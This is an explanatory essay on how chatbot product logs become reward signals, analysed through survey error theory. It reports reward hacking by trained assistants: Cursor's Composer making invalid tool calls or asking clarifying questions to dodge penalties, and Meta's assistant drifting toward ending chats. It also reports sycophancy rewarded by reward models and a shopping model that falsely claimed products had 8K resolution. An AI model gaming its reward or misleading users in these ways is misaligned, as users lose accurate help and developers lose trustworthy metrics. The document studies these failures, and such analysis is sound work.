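# Survey Error in Behavioural Logs Used to Train AI Assistants

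## How product logs become training signal, and what survey error theory offers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI are large language models trained to answer requests in ways people find useful. For years, most of the evidence about which answers are good came from paid annotators, who compared answers under written guidelines. Developers now also use records of what ordinary people do with the product, such as tapping a heart under an answer, coming back the next day, or keeping code the assistant wrote. These records are called behavioural logs. Companies make them while running a product, not to measure what people prefer.

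Logs cost little, and they come from the people the assistant is meant for. They can also mislead, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Survey statisticians have long analysed such errors with a framework called total survey error, which classifies everything that can go wrong between posing a question about a population and estimating the answer.

### From a tap to a changed model

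Suppose someone tells Meta AI, the chatbot in Meta's apps, about a bad day and likes the reply. They press and hold the reply and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what Meta did with these hearts.

The app logs an event when a user puts a heart on an answer, which happens for about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. To turn these events into training data, the team stored each answer with the user's latest message, up to ten turns of conversation, and a label of 1 if the answer had a heart and 0 if not. A 0 can therefore mean that the user disliked the answer, never discovered that a long press adds a heart, or had put the phone down.

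The team then assembled a million labelled examples, raising the share of hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. They took Llama3-8B, a fairly small language model, replaced its text output with a single score, and trained it to predict the label. The result is a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, defined here as how likely it is to get a heart. Its score is then used to train the assistant.

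In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives scores for them, and is trained to produce more answers like those that scored well. Meta's assistant, a much larger model, wrote four answers to each prompt. Training moved the assistant towards the best-scoring answer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in the score. Meta trained three versions of the assistant, giving the hearts model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned users to them.

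The version trained with a weight of 0.1 on the hearts reward got 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without it, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more. The tone became more cheerful, but scores from the helpfulness model fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% without the reward to 2.0% and 2.8% with it, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The assistant's learned values, meaning the kinds of answers and trade-offs it consistently favours after training, had moved towards warmth and towards ending conversations, though only the warmth looks like something users had asked for.

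*Reactions*, such as hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, are deliberate judgements of an answer that a user can give with one tap instead of typing. *Engagement* is behaviour that shows continued use. Meta's retention measure, for example, records whether a new user is still active between day 8 and day 14, so that the company can see whether its product keeps people. Han and colleagues used retention to choose among reactions, and they list a return the next day as one of the signals a developer could train on directly.

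An *operational record* is an entry made to run a service, such as a ticket status, a billing code or an edit in a code base. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, described a loop that turns user responses into rewards and can ship a new version of the agent every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported that the rate at which Composer 1.5's edits persist in users' code rose by 2.28% in A/B tests, which give different users different versions. The code is in the project because a programmer needs it to run, and any information its survival gives about the agent is a by-product.

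A logged event can become a training label with very little processing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified code-completion plug-in that counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab. It counts the suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes other edits or if ten seconds pass without a Tab, even if the programmer is still reading. Training uses these labels directly as rewards, without a reward model.

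### Reward models for labels and for pairs

Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to answer y on prompt x. With binary labels the model converts the score into a probability:

P(heart | x, y) = σ(r(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts r to minimize a penalty, the binary cross-entropy, which is −ln P when an answer gets a heart and −ln(1 − P) when it does not. If the model gave an answer a 10% chance of a heart, the penalty is 2.30 if the answer gets one and 0.11 if it doesn't. Raising the share of hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%, as Meta did, multiplies the odds of a heart for every answer by about 111. The outputs then no longer match real heart rates, but a well-fitted model still ranks the answers in the same order because every score rises by the same 4.7.

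Annotators usually deliver pairs instead: this answer is better than that one. For pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If the first answer scores 1.2 and the second 0.2, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the first answer is predicted to win 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. If annotators preferred the first answer 90 times in 100, training would push the difference towards ln 9, or about 2.2. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that real preferences violate both assumptions.

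The two kinds of model are closely related. If two answers each have their own chance of getting a heart, independently of the other, and exactly one gets it, the probability that it was the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), which is again the Bradley-Terry formula. When the first answer's odds of a heart are twice the second's, this probability is two-thirds. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argued that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, whatever the scale of its scores, and that ordinary binary classifiers can do this too. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups.

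Pairwise comparisons by annotators hold more fixed than logs do. An annotator who compares two answers judges both on the same prompt and at about the same time, so a generous annotator and a harsh one can reach the same verdict. A log usually has one answer per prompt, from one user. Researchers therefore have to compare conversations to tell whether a heart came from the answer, the person or the topic, and hearts are concentrated in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The "bye" result is what one would expect when a reward model attributes an effect of the situation to the answer.

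### Total survey error

*Total Survey Error in Practice* (Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017) defines total survey error as the accumulation of all errors that may arise in designing a survey and in collecting, processing and analysing its data. Statisticians began developing this framework in the 1940s to deal with the ways real surveys differ from textbook random samples.

Survey error has two sides. *The total survey error framework* (Salganik) gives the example of a survey on privacy attitudes in France. The researcher has to infer each person's attitude from their answers, which is a problem of measurement, and the attitudes of all French adults from the people who answered, which is a problem of representation. Solving one problem does not solve the other. The table splits both sides into components. It uses an illustrative survey from *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024)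 on the share of US adults without health insurance; the errors in the cells are invented.

| Component | In the insurance survey | In a log of hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error: the recorded concept is not the one wanted | The question covers having a policy; the researcher wants to know who can afford care | A heart expresses thanks; the developer wants to know whether the answer helped |
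| Measurement error: the recorded value departs from the true value of its concept | A respondent forgets that a policy has lapsed | A user hits the heart by accident |
| Processing error: handling the data adds a mistake | A clerk types "yes" for "no" | A script attaches the heart to the wrong answer |
| Coverage error: some units cannot appear | The address list omits people without a fixed home | One version of the app has no heart button |
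| Sampling error: a different draw would give a different result | Another thousand adults would give a slightly different share | Another million conversations would give slightly different scores |
| Nonresponse error: those who respond differ from the rest | Uninsured people open the door less often | Delighted users tap and mildly satisfied ones do not |

Survey textbooks often add adjustment error, which arises when statisticians reweight the responses to match the population. With logs, the same scripts handle weighting, filtering and labelling, so it is simpler to count adjustment error as processing error.

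All these components feed into two quantities. Salganik asks the reader to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth is the bias; the scatter of the estimates around their own average is the variance. The usual summary of the two is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

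For a percentage from n independent answers, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as n grows. The bias has no n in it. Suppose that 60% of all answers satisfy the people who get them, but that among answers with a reaction the figure is 70%, because satisfied users tap more readily:

| Reactions in the log | Bias | Standard error (root of the variance) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
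| 100 | 10 points | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| 10,000 | 10 points | 0.46 points | 10.01 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10 points | 0.046 points | 10.00 points |

The estimate from the million reactions has a root mean squared error of 10 points, the same as an estimate from a random sample of 24 answers with an honest verdict on each. Its margin of error is so small that it looks almost perfectly accurate.

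Meta's experiment has the same structure. With a million prompts for each version, the 95% interval for the larger gain in hearts runs from 0.0187 to 0.0374 percentage points, on a base of 0.1%. A hundred times as many prompts would make that interval ten times narrower but would not reduce any bias from the goodbyes. The variance may also be underestimated, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though they assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, and one user can send many prompts. For the smaller gain, which has a p-value of 0.034, clustering that raised the variance by about 17% would push the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, their reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the live heart rate. This is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts, but even a model that predicted them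 perfectly would reproduce whatever bias they have.

In *Total Survey Error*, a talk on adapting the framework to big data, Biemer (2014) said that "'N all' does not imply 'error 0'" and that volume does not overcome random errors either. The claim about random errors is too strong for a plain average, where random mistakes cancel as the count grows, but it is right for a model that learns differences between answers. If 10% of labels flip at random, two kinds of answer with true approval rates of 80% and 60% will have measured rates of 74% and 58%. The measured gap is 16 points instead of 20, and collecting more labels does not correct it.

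Reducing one component of error can also increase another. Pursuing reluctant respondents reduces nonresponse but can bring in careless answers, and a more complete address list can bring in people who then refuse, as Biemer and colleagues point out. A chatbot maker who moves the heart reaction from a long press to a visible button faces a similar tradeoff, because more users react but some do so by accident.

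Researchers rarely measure all the error in a survey, according to Groves and Lyberg (2010) in *Total survey error*. The designs needed to estimate each component are burdensome, most surveys do without them, and the framework has proved most useful for planning. Total error can be measured where better records exist. *An empirical total survey error decomposition using data combination* estimates total error for the dollars that two large US government transfer programmes paid out, and splits it into coverage, missing answers to single questions, and measurement. Someone auditing a log needs similarly reliable records to compare it with, and usually has to pay for them.

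### From surveys to found data and training data

Statisticians have been extending the framework beyond surveys for over a decade. Biemer classified errors by where they appear in the data file. Rows can be missing, duplicated or included by mistake (such as those generated by a script testing the chatbot), a column can hold something other than its name suggests, and a cell can be wrong or empty. This classification works for any table, but it doesn't identify the source of an error.

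Biemer and Amaya, in *Total Error Frameworks for Found Data*, distinguish designed data, collected to answer a statistical question, from found data, which exist for another reason but turn out to be informative. Behavioural logs are found data. Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon (2020), in *Total error in a big data world*, built a single error framework for both kinds and applied it to data on the floor area of American homes, comparing a 2015 energy survey with the databases of Zillow, Acxiom and CoreLogic. With a single framework, researchers don't have to treat either source as the truth. The same advantage applies when comparing paid annotators with user logs, since each has defenders who treat it as the truth.

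Social media research is closer still to the assistant's case. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) goes through a study based on online traces stage by stage and matches each error to its survey counterpart, though some match only loosely. One of these is platform affordances error, which arises because a platform's design and customs shape what people do on it. If users can only "like" a post, for example, the data don't record disapproval. Sen and colleagues also note that, to an outside researcher, a user whom the design discourages from leaving any trace looks the same as someone who is not on the platform. The company that runs an assistant is better placed, because it holds the conversations that drew no reaction and can at least compare them with those that did.

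Eckman and colleagues extended the framework to AI training data. They argue that paid labelling, which resembles a web survey, has the same two requirements: accurate answers, and a set of people who represent the relevant population. When the second isn't met, the labels are biased if willingness to take part correlates with the tendency to give a certain label. Their example is a keen cyclist who is more willing than most to label photographs of blocked bike lanes, and also sees violations where others see none. Nearly the same argument applies to hearts, because a user who enjoys chatting to the assistant may both use it more and be more inclined to heart a given reply.

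Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model measurement error by treating a label as the item's true value plus errors from the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable habits, and the occasion, such as fatigue. They tested the model on a language task with several annotators per item and found evidence for each source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to the evaluation of models. On 141 safety items, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%, so spending on more judges would improve precision more than spending on more wordings. Both methods need several judgements of the same item, but a log typically offers one user's reaction to one answer on one occasion, which is not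 enough to separate the three errors.

### Where the analogy strains

Survey researchers write a question, test it and put it to every respondent in the same words. A chatbot user who leaves a heart has not been asked a question, so the heart may mean "thank you", "I agree", "that was funny" or "goodnight". Without a question, there is no agreed true answer against which to measure error. The developer has to define one afterwards by stating the target quantity, which specifies what the log is meant to represent, in which population, over what period and in whose judgement.

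Product logs also have no sample design. In a random sample, the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and can weight by it. The corresponding figure for a log is the reaction propensity, the probability that a user reacts at all to a given answer. Nobody sets this probability, so the developer has to estimate it, and it can vary with the same qualities of the answer that the developer hopes to learn about.

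The purpose differs as well. A survey produces a population figure, while a reward model produces a ranking of answers. When training keeps the best of four answers, an error that adds the same amount to all four scores drops out, so a log can be far off about how satisfied users are and still rank their answers correctly. The converse is more awkward. A log that overstates approval of long answers and understates approval of short ones by equal amounts may have a flawless average and train the assistant to ramble. Error of this kind, whose size depends on features of the answer, is differential error, and the mean squared error of a population average can miss it completely. (The scale of the scores does matter once a developer adds several rewards together or sets them against a penalty for drift.)

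"Representative" means different things in survey research and machine learning. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) explains that ideal survey data have the same proportions as the population, while machine learning prefers equal numbers of each class and oversamples the rare ones. Multiplying the share of hearts by a hundred would ruin an unweighted satisfaction survey, but it was sensible for Meta's reward model.

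The largest difference from surveys is that a trained assistant goes back to users and produces the next log, whereas a survey estimate stays in a report. Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. This seemingly harmless cleaning rule meant that broken calls were never penalised, and Composer began to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had to put those examples back in as failures. Eckman and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in surveys, where respondents notice that answering "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no" to finish sooner. In training, by contrast, an optimiser searches for such loopholes.

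Jackson and colleagues also see the loop as protection. Real users want their code to work and are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report. The authors acknowledge that this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. Where it does not, metrics that suggest satisfaction can rise while the product gets worse, and users' complaints have to reach the company outside the reward. In another episode, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed when the share of responses containing an edit, which it tracked separately, began to fall.

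## Defining the target and telling harmful errors from harmless ones

Cursor's engineers trust their training loop as long as the reward captures what users want. A developer has to define what the log should measure before checking whether it does, or calling a particular heart or kept edit an error. Some large errors leave the trained assistant unchanged, while some small ones change it a great deal.

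### Writing down the target quantity

Social scientists call the target quantity an estimand. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, urge researchers to define it precisely, without reference to any statistical model, and only then to connect it to data. An estimand combines a quantity for each unit with the population of units to average over. For an assistant, this means settling whose judgement counts, over which population, at what time and for which unit. A log of hearts settles all four by accident:

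| | What the log of hearts records | One possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement | The user's, if they bother to tap | The user's, whether or not they tap |
| Population | All logged answers, so heavy users count most | All adult users, each counted once |
| Time | The moment of reading | A week later, after acting on the answer |
| Unit | One answer | One answer, compared with another to the same prompt |

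Suppose a user could have received either of two answers. The target in the right-hand column is how much more likely the user would be to say a week later that the first answer had helped than to say the second had, averaged over adult users. No log contains this quantity, because each user saw only one of the answers. Specification error is the gap between what the log measures, such as a perfectly recorded heart reaction, and how the user will feel next week.

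Which of two assistants looks better can depend on when they are judged. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3-8B to advise shoppers, with a larger model playing the customers. The simulated customers gave one version feedback as soon as the conversation ended, and gave the other feedback only after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other.

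Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the first version was rated 2.65 and the second 3.71, with regret rates of 64% and 23%. A log of immediate ratings would not have shown this difference. In the same simulated shop, a Llama-2 model trained on immediate feedback told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

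Evidence from everyday use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again when a related email appears, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed. But the study had eight participants, and trust was the only one of five measures to reach significance (p = 0.045). Asking people whether they would now rate a conversation differently may also prompt some to change their rating.

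Deciding whose judgement counts includes deciding how to combine the judgements of people who disagree. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer short answers, with a reward gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer long ones, with a gap of 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the short answer wins 53% of comparisons, yet the average gap favours the long answer by 0.2. A population in which everyone prefers short answers by 0.1 would produce almost the same win rate.

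This is why pooled, anonymous choices cannot identify the average preference, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that adding each person's response time can make the average identifiable, even with a single choice per person. The time before a user presses the heart button is less informative, because it includes reading the answer and finding the button.

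The target also depends on how much each person counts. If the heaviest 10% of users send half the messages and like chatty answers 80% of the time, while everyone else likes them 50% of the time, approval of chatty answers is 65% per message and 53% per person. Either can be a sensible target, but a log gives the per-message figure unless someone reweights it.

Stated preferences and actual choices are different targets. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort a task required had a correlation of 0.60. Users gave the two similar mean ranks (2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort), so they mainly failed to notice how much more strongly effort correlated with their choices.

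The unit being measured also needs to be defined carefully. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants sent one prompt to four models at once and judged the opening answers, then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes. The first judgement compares answers to the same prompt, but the conversations then diverge, so a later ranking also reflects how each one developed. Among logged signals, a heart applies to an answer, a closed ticket to a conversation and a return the next day to a person, so adding them into one reward mixes three units.

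When people are asked a question, its wording also helps define the target. In a log of reactions, the closest thing to a question is the icon on the button. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested the effect of wording by giving groups of nine people differently worded questions about which behaviour they preferred. The wording could bring their labels closer to a chosen mathematical model of preference, and training on those labels produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

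### When there is no preference to record

Even a carefully defined target may have no value for some people, because they have no view of the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check for this before working out how to combine responses. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human judgements.) They distinguish four kinds of response. The examples are pairs or triples of ratings that one person gave to the same exchange in PRISM, a public dataset with a 100-point scale:

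| Kind of response | Example | Signal about values | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | A routine greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Partial | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
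| Measurement artifact: the process of rating went wrong | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | None | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Strongest | Train on it |

Their diagnostics are based on the idea that a genuine preference should survive irrelevant changes. A developer can ask for the same judgement on another day, reword the item without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or compare responses to several items that involve the same value. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference.

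None of these checks detects people who each apply a criterion consistently but interpret it differently from one another. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every check. In survey terms, at least one of these interpretations is a specification error. Detecting the difference requires interviews or statistical comparisons of how groups respond to the same items.

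Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the researchers classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Because these ratings had already proved unstable, the 57% is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

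In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version. Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing these raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise. But the scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will rarely give equivalent prompts very different ratings. It is still unclear whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

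Logs of reactions probably contain fewer non-attitudes than paid ratings, because a user with no opinion of a greeting can ignore it. Engagement logs, however, record whether each user returns the next day, whatever the user thought of the answers. The diagnostics also need repeated judgements, which a developer would have to create, for example by asking randomly chosen users to judge an old answer again or by randomly varying a button's label.

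### Which errors change the assistant

Let r*(x, y) be the target quantity for answer y to prompt x, expressed on the reward model's scale. Training uses a reward that differs from it by some error:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + e(x, y)

Here e includes every error introduced between the user's judgement and the reward model's score. Whether e matters depends on how training uses r. A common method maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the original model, π₀. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over answers from the new model, π. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. A small β allows training to move the model far from π₀ to increase the reward.

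The ideal result of this training is a tilted version of the original model:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For any candidate model μ, the objective can be rewritten as β ln Z(x) − β KL(μ‖π). The first term is fixed, and the second is at its best, zero, only when μ equals π.

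Now take a feature g of answers, equal to 1 if an answer is warm and 0 if it is plain. Writing E₀ for an average over the original model's answers to one prompt, the share of warm answers after training is

E₀[g · exp(r/β)] / E₀[exp(r/β)]

When optimization is weak, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. The share becomes E₀[g] + (E₀[g·r] − E₀[g]·E₀[r])/β, and the expression in brackets is the covariance of the feature with the reward. Splitting the reward into truth and error gives

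shift in g ≈ (1/β) · [Cov(g, r*) + Cov(g, e)]

averaged over prompts. The first term is the change the developer wanted, and the second is the bias. An error therefore biases learned values when it covaries with a feature among answers to the same prompt. For a yes-or-no feature with share p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average error with the feature and without it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result along with an exact version for any strength of optimization. (They use β for the inverse of the quantity here.)

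Suppose that warm and plain answers are equally good and equally common, but that the reward overrates every warm answer by 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by exp(0.2/β):

| β | Share of warm answers after training | Share according to the covariance formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 100% |

If the reward overrates both styles by 0.2, both probabilities grow by the same factor, which dividing by Z(x) cancels, so the share stays at 50% for every β. The covariance formula gives the right direction in each row, but its estimate of the size is no longer reliable at β = 0.1.

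Small errors in labels can grow in the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider annotators whose judgement shifts under stress. If 20% of labels come from stressed annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits that split exactly gives the comforting answer a reward 0.12 higher. With β = 0.1, this would raise the comforting answer's share of the assistant's answers from 50% to 77%. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that stress has this effect on preference labels.

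A log can show a difference in reward between styles even when style makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. Suppose companionship chats average a reward of 0.5 and coding chats 0.1, regardless of style, and that 80% of companionship answers and 20% of coding answers are warm. With equal numbers of each chat, warm answers average 0.42 and plain ones 0.18, although warmth has no effect on reward. If the reward model separates the effect of topic from that of style, this difference won't lead training to change the style. But with only one answer per prompt to learn from, the model may attribute the effect of topic to warmth, and its error then varies among answers to the same prompt.

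Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. For prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had an assistant write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the assistant agree more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often where correction did.

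The experiment is better evidence for the predicted direction than for the predicted size, because the researchers deliberately generated equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers. If an assistant almost never agrees with false claims, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and weak optimization would barely change how often it does so.

Errors are also unusually easy to identify in the case of sycophancy, because if the target is accuracy, any reward advantage for endorsing a falsehood is an error. Some of the reward advantage for warmth or length, however, may be deserved. A developer can measure Cov(g, r) by having the reward model score many answers to one prompt, but separating r* from e requires a reference subsample, which is a random sample of interactions judged by a better and more expensive method.

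### Random error and differential error

Suppose that each label in a set of comparisons has the same probability ε of being the wrong way round. If a share p of people prefer the first answer, the recorded share is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With a flip rate of ε = 20%, a true preference of 70% appears in the data as 62%. Any flip rate below 50% likewise weakens the measured preference without reversing it. Here the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A developer could restore the original tilt for this pair alone by multiplying β by 0.58, but no single β corrects every pair, because strong preferences shrink more. A 95% preference appears as 77%, which cuts the reward gap by more than half. Random flips can therefore change how an assistant weighs one quality against another even when they reverse no comparison.

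A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for the flips on average. In the example, (0.62 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) gives back 70%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds this kind of correction into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In practice the flip rate is unknown, and the method tunes it using held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the correction divides by zero. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) offers a robustness guarantee at any flip rate below 50% for loss functions with a particular symmetry.

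Experiments show a similar tolerance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings after replacing some of them with random ones, then measured how often the models picked the better answer. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the ratings randomized, 76% with half, 72% with three-quarters, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them. Shifting the ratings systematically made almost no difference, as expected, because that kind of error largely cancels when answers are compared.

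Real noise is less uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically bring more disagreement. If the flip rate depends only on the prompt and stays below 50%, the assistant learns less from the difficult prompts but does not learn reversed preferences. If the flip rate depends on the answers, the error is differential and can reverse a ranking.

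Suppose 60% of people find a plain answer more useful than a warm one. If the log records the wrong preference for 20% of the people in each group, the plain answer still wins with 56%. Now suppose that, because people react to the warm answer's kindness, the log wrongly records a preference for it among 30% of those who found the plain answer more useful, but makes the opposite mistake for only 5% of those who found the warm answer more useful. The overall error rate is again 20%, but the plain answer now gets 44%, and training makes the assistant warmer but less useful. An auditor who measured only the overall error rate would see no difference between the two logs.

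The recorded share can't differ from the true share by more than the proportion of wrong labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, a preference above 70% can't be reversed, even if every mistake favours the same answer. Narrower preferences can be, and once an assistant is fairly good, many comparisons between its answers are likely to be close.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that random error also averages out more slowly when annotators share working conditions. In their example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation does not change the average shift in their labels.

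Researchers have found signs of differential error in both annotation and logs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines preference models that overvalue superficial features and traces the problem to an imbalance of those features between chosen and rejected answers in the training data. The researchers varied one feature of an answer at a time, which comes close to the within-prompt comparison the covariance test requires.

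The evidence from logs is less direct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations with "disempowerment potential", where an assistant risks distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Thumbs-up made up a larger share of reactions in these conversations than overall. If the target is the user's judgement on reflection, this suggests a worrying error, with ratings favouring conversations that could harm the user. But the comparison is between different conversations, so their topics or users may explain some of the difference.

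### Where the test stops being enough

An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt matters when developers compare rewards across prompts. For example, a team might keep the highest-scoring tenth of all logged conversations for the assistant to imitate. If users put hearts on companionship chats however good or bad the answer is, those chats will fill the set and push out the coding examples.

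A constant error can also matter when the assistant can steer the conversation. Suppose emotional conversations score 0.3 too high regardless of what the assistant writes. This does not affect training on single answers, but training on whole conversations rewards an assistant that answers a request for a recipe and then asks how the user is feeling, because that question leads to an overrated emotional conversation. The covariance test misses this error when applied to single answers, but it still works if the unit is the conversation and x is its opening prompt, since the error then differs among the conversations that could follow.

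Strong optimization causes a different problem, because its result depends more on the best-scoring answers than on averages. Suppose plain and warm answers are equally common and every plain answer scores 0. Of the warm answers, 99% score −0.05 and the other 1% score +1 by mistake. Warm answers have the lower average, so the covariance between warmth and score is negative, and at β = 1 their share falls to 49.2%. At β = 0.1, where optimization is stronger, their share rises to 99.5%, and nearly all of these are answers that scored +1 by mistake. Shapira and colleagues warn of the same reversal, in which a few extreme scores outweigh the average gap.

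These mistakes need not follow any pattern in the log. A reward model trained on limited data will overrate some answers by chance, and an optimizer that searches widely enough will find them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how far optimization can usefully go. With M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K from the original model, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

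√min(ln M, K)

Once the divergence K exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, further divergence does not increase the true reward and may reduce it. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 units (ln 10).

In experiments testing the formula, a large reward model stood in for true preferences, and small reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The pattern held even when random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels, although for the smallest model it was unclear whether √ln M or ln M fit the data better. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training an assistant, and the added noise was random. They therefore show how far a developer can optimise when label errors are random, but a differential error could do harm well before that point.

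*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a penalty for drifting from the original model also offers less protection than it seems to when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose an answer has probability q under the original model and a reward that is too high by z. Raising its probability to a small share s adds about s·z to the reward and about β·s·ln(s/q) to the penalty, where β is the penalty's weight, so the reward minus the penalty rises whenever z exceeds β·ln(s/q).

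If errors follow a bell curve, ln(1/q) grows like z² for answers with a large z, so the penalty eventually exceeds the reward gained from the error. If the probability of such answers falls only as a power of z, ln(1/q) grows like ln z. A few worthless answers can then receive very large rewards while the measured drift stays close to zero. A cap on reward scores limits these rewards, but an error of 1 can be enough, as the example of the warm answers shows.

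## Coverage: people, tasks and answers missing from the log

The errors described so far affect answers that somebody could judge. A log also leaves out people who don't use the assistant, conversations the company isn't allowed to train on, and answers the assistant never wrote. Coverage error arises when what is missing differs from what the log contains.

### Who stays out of the log

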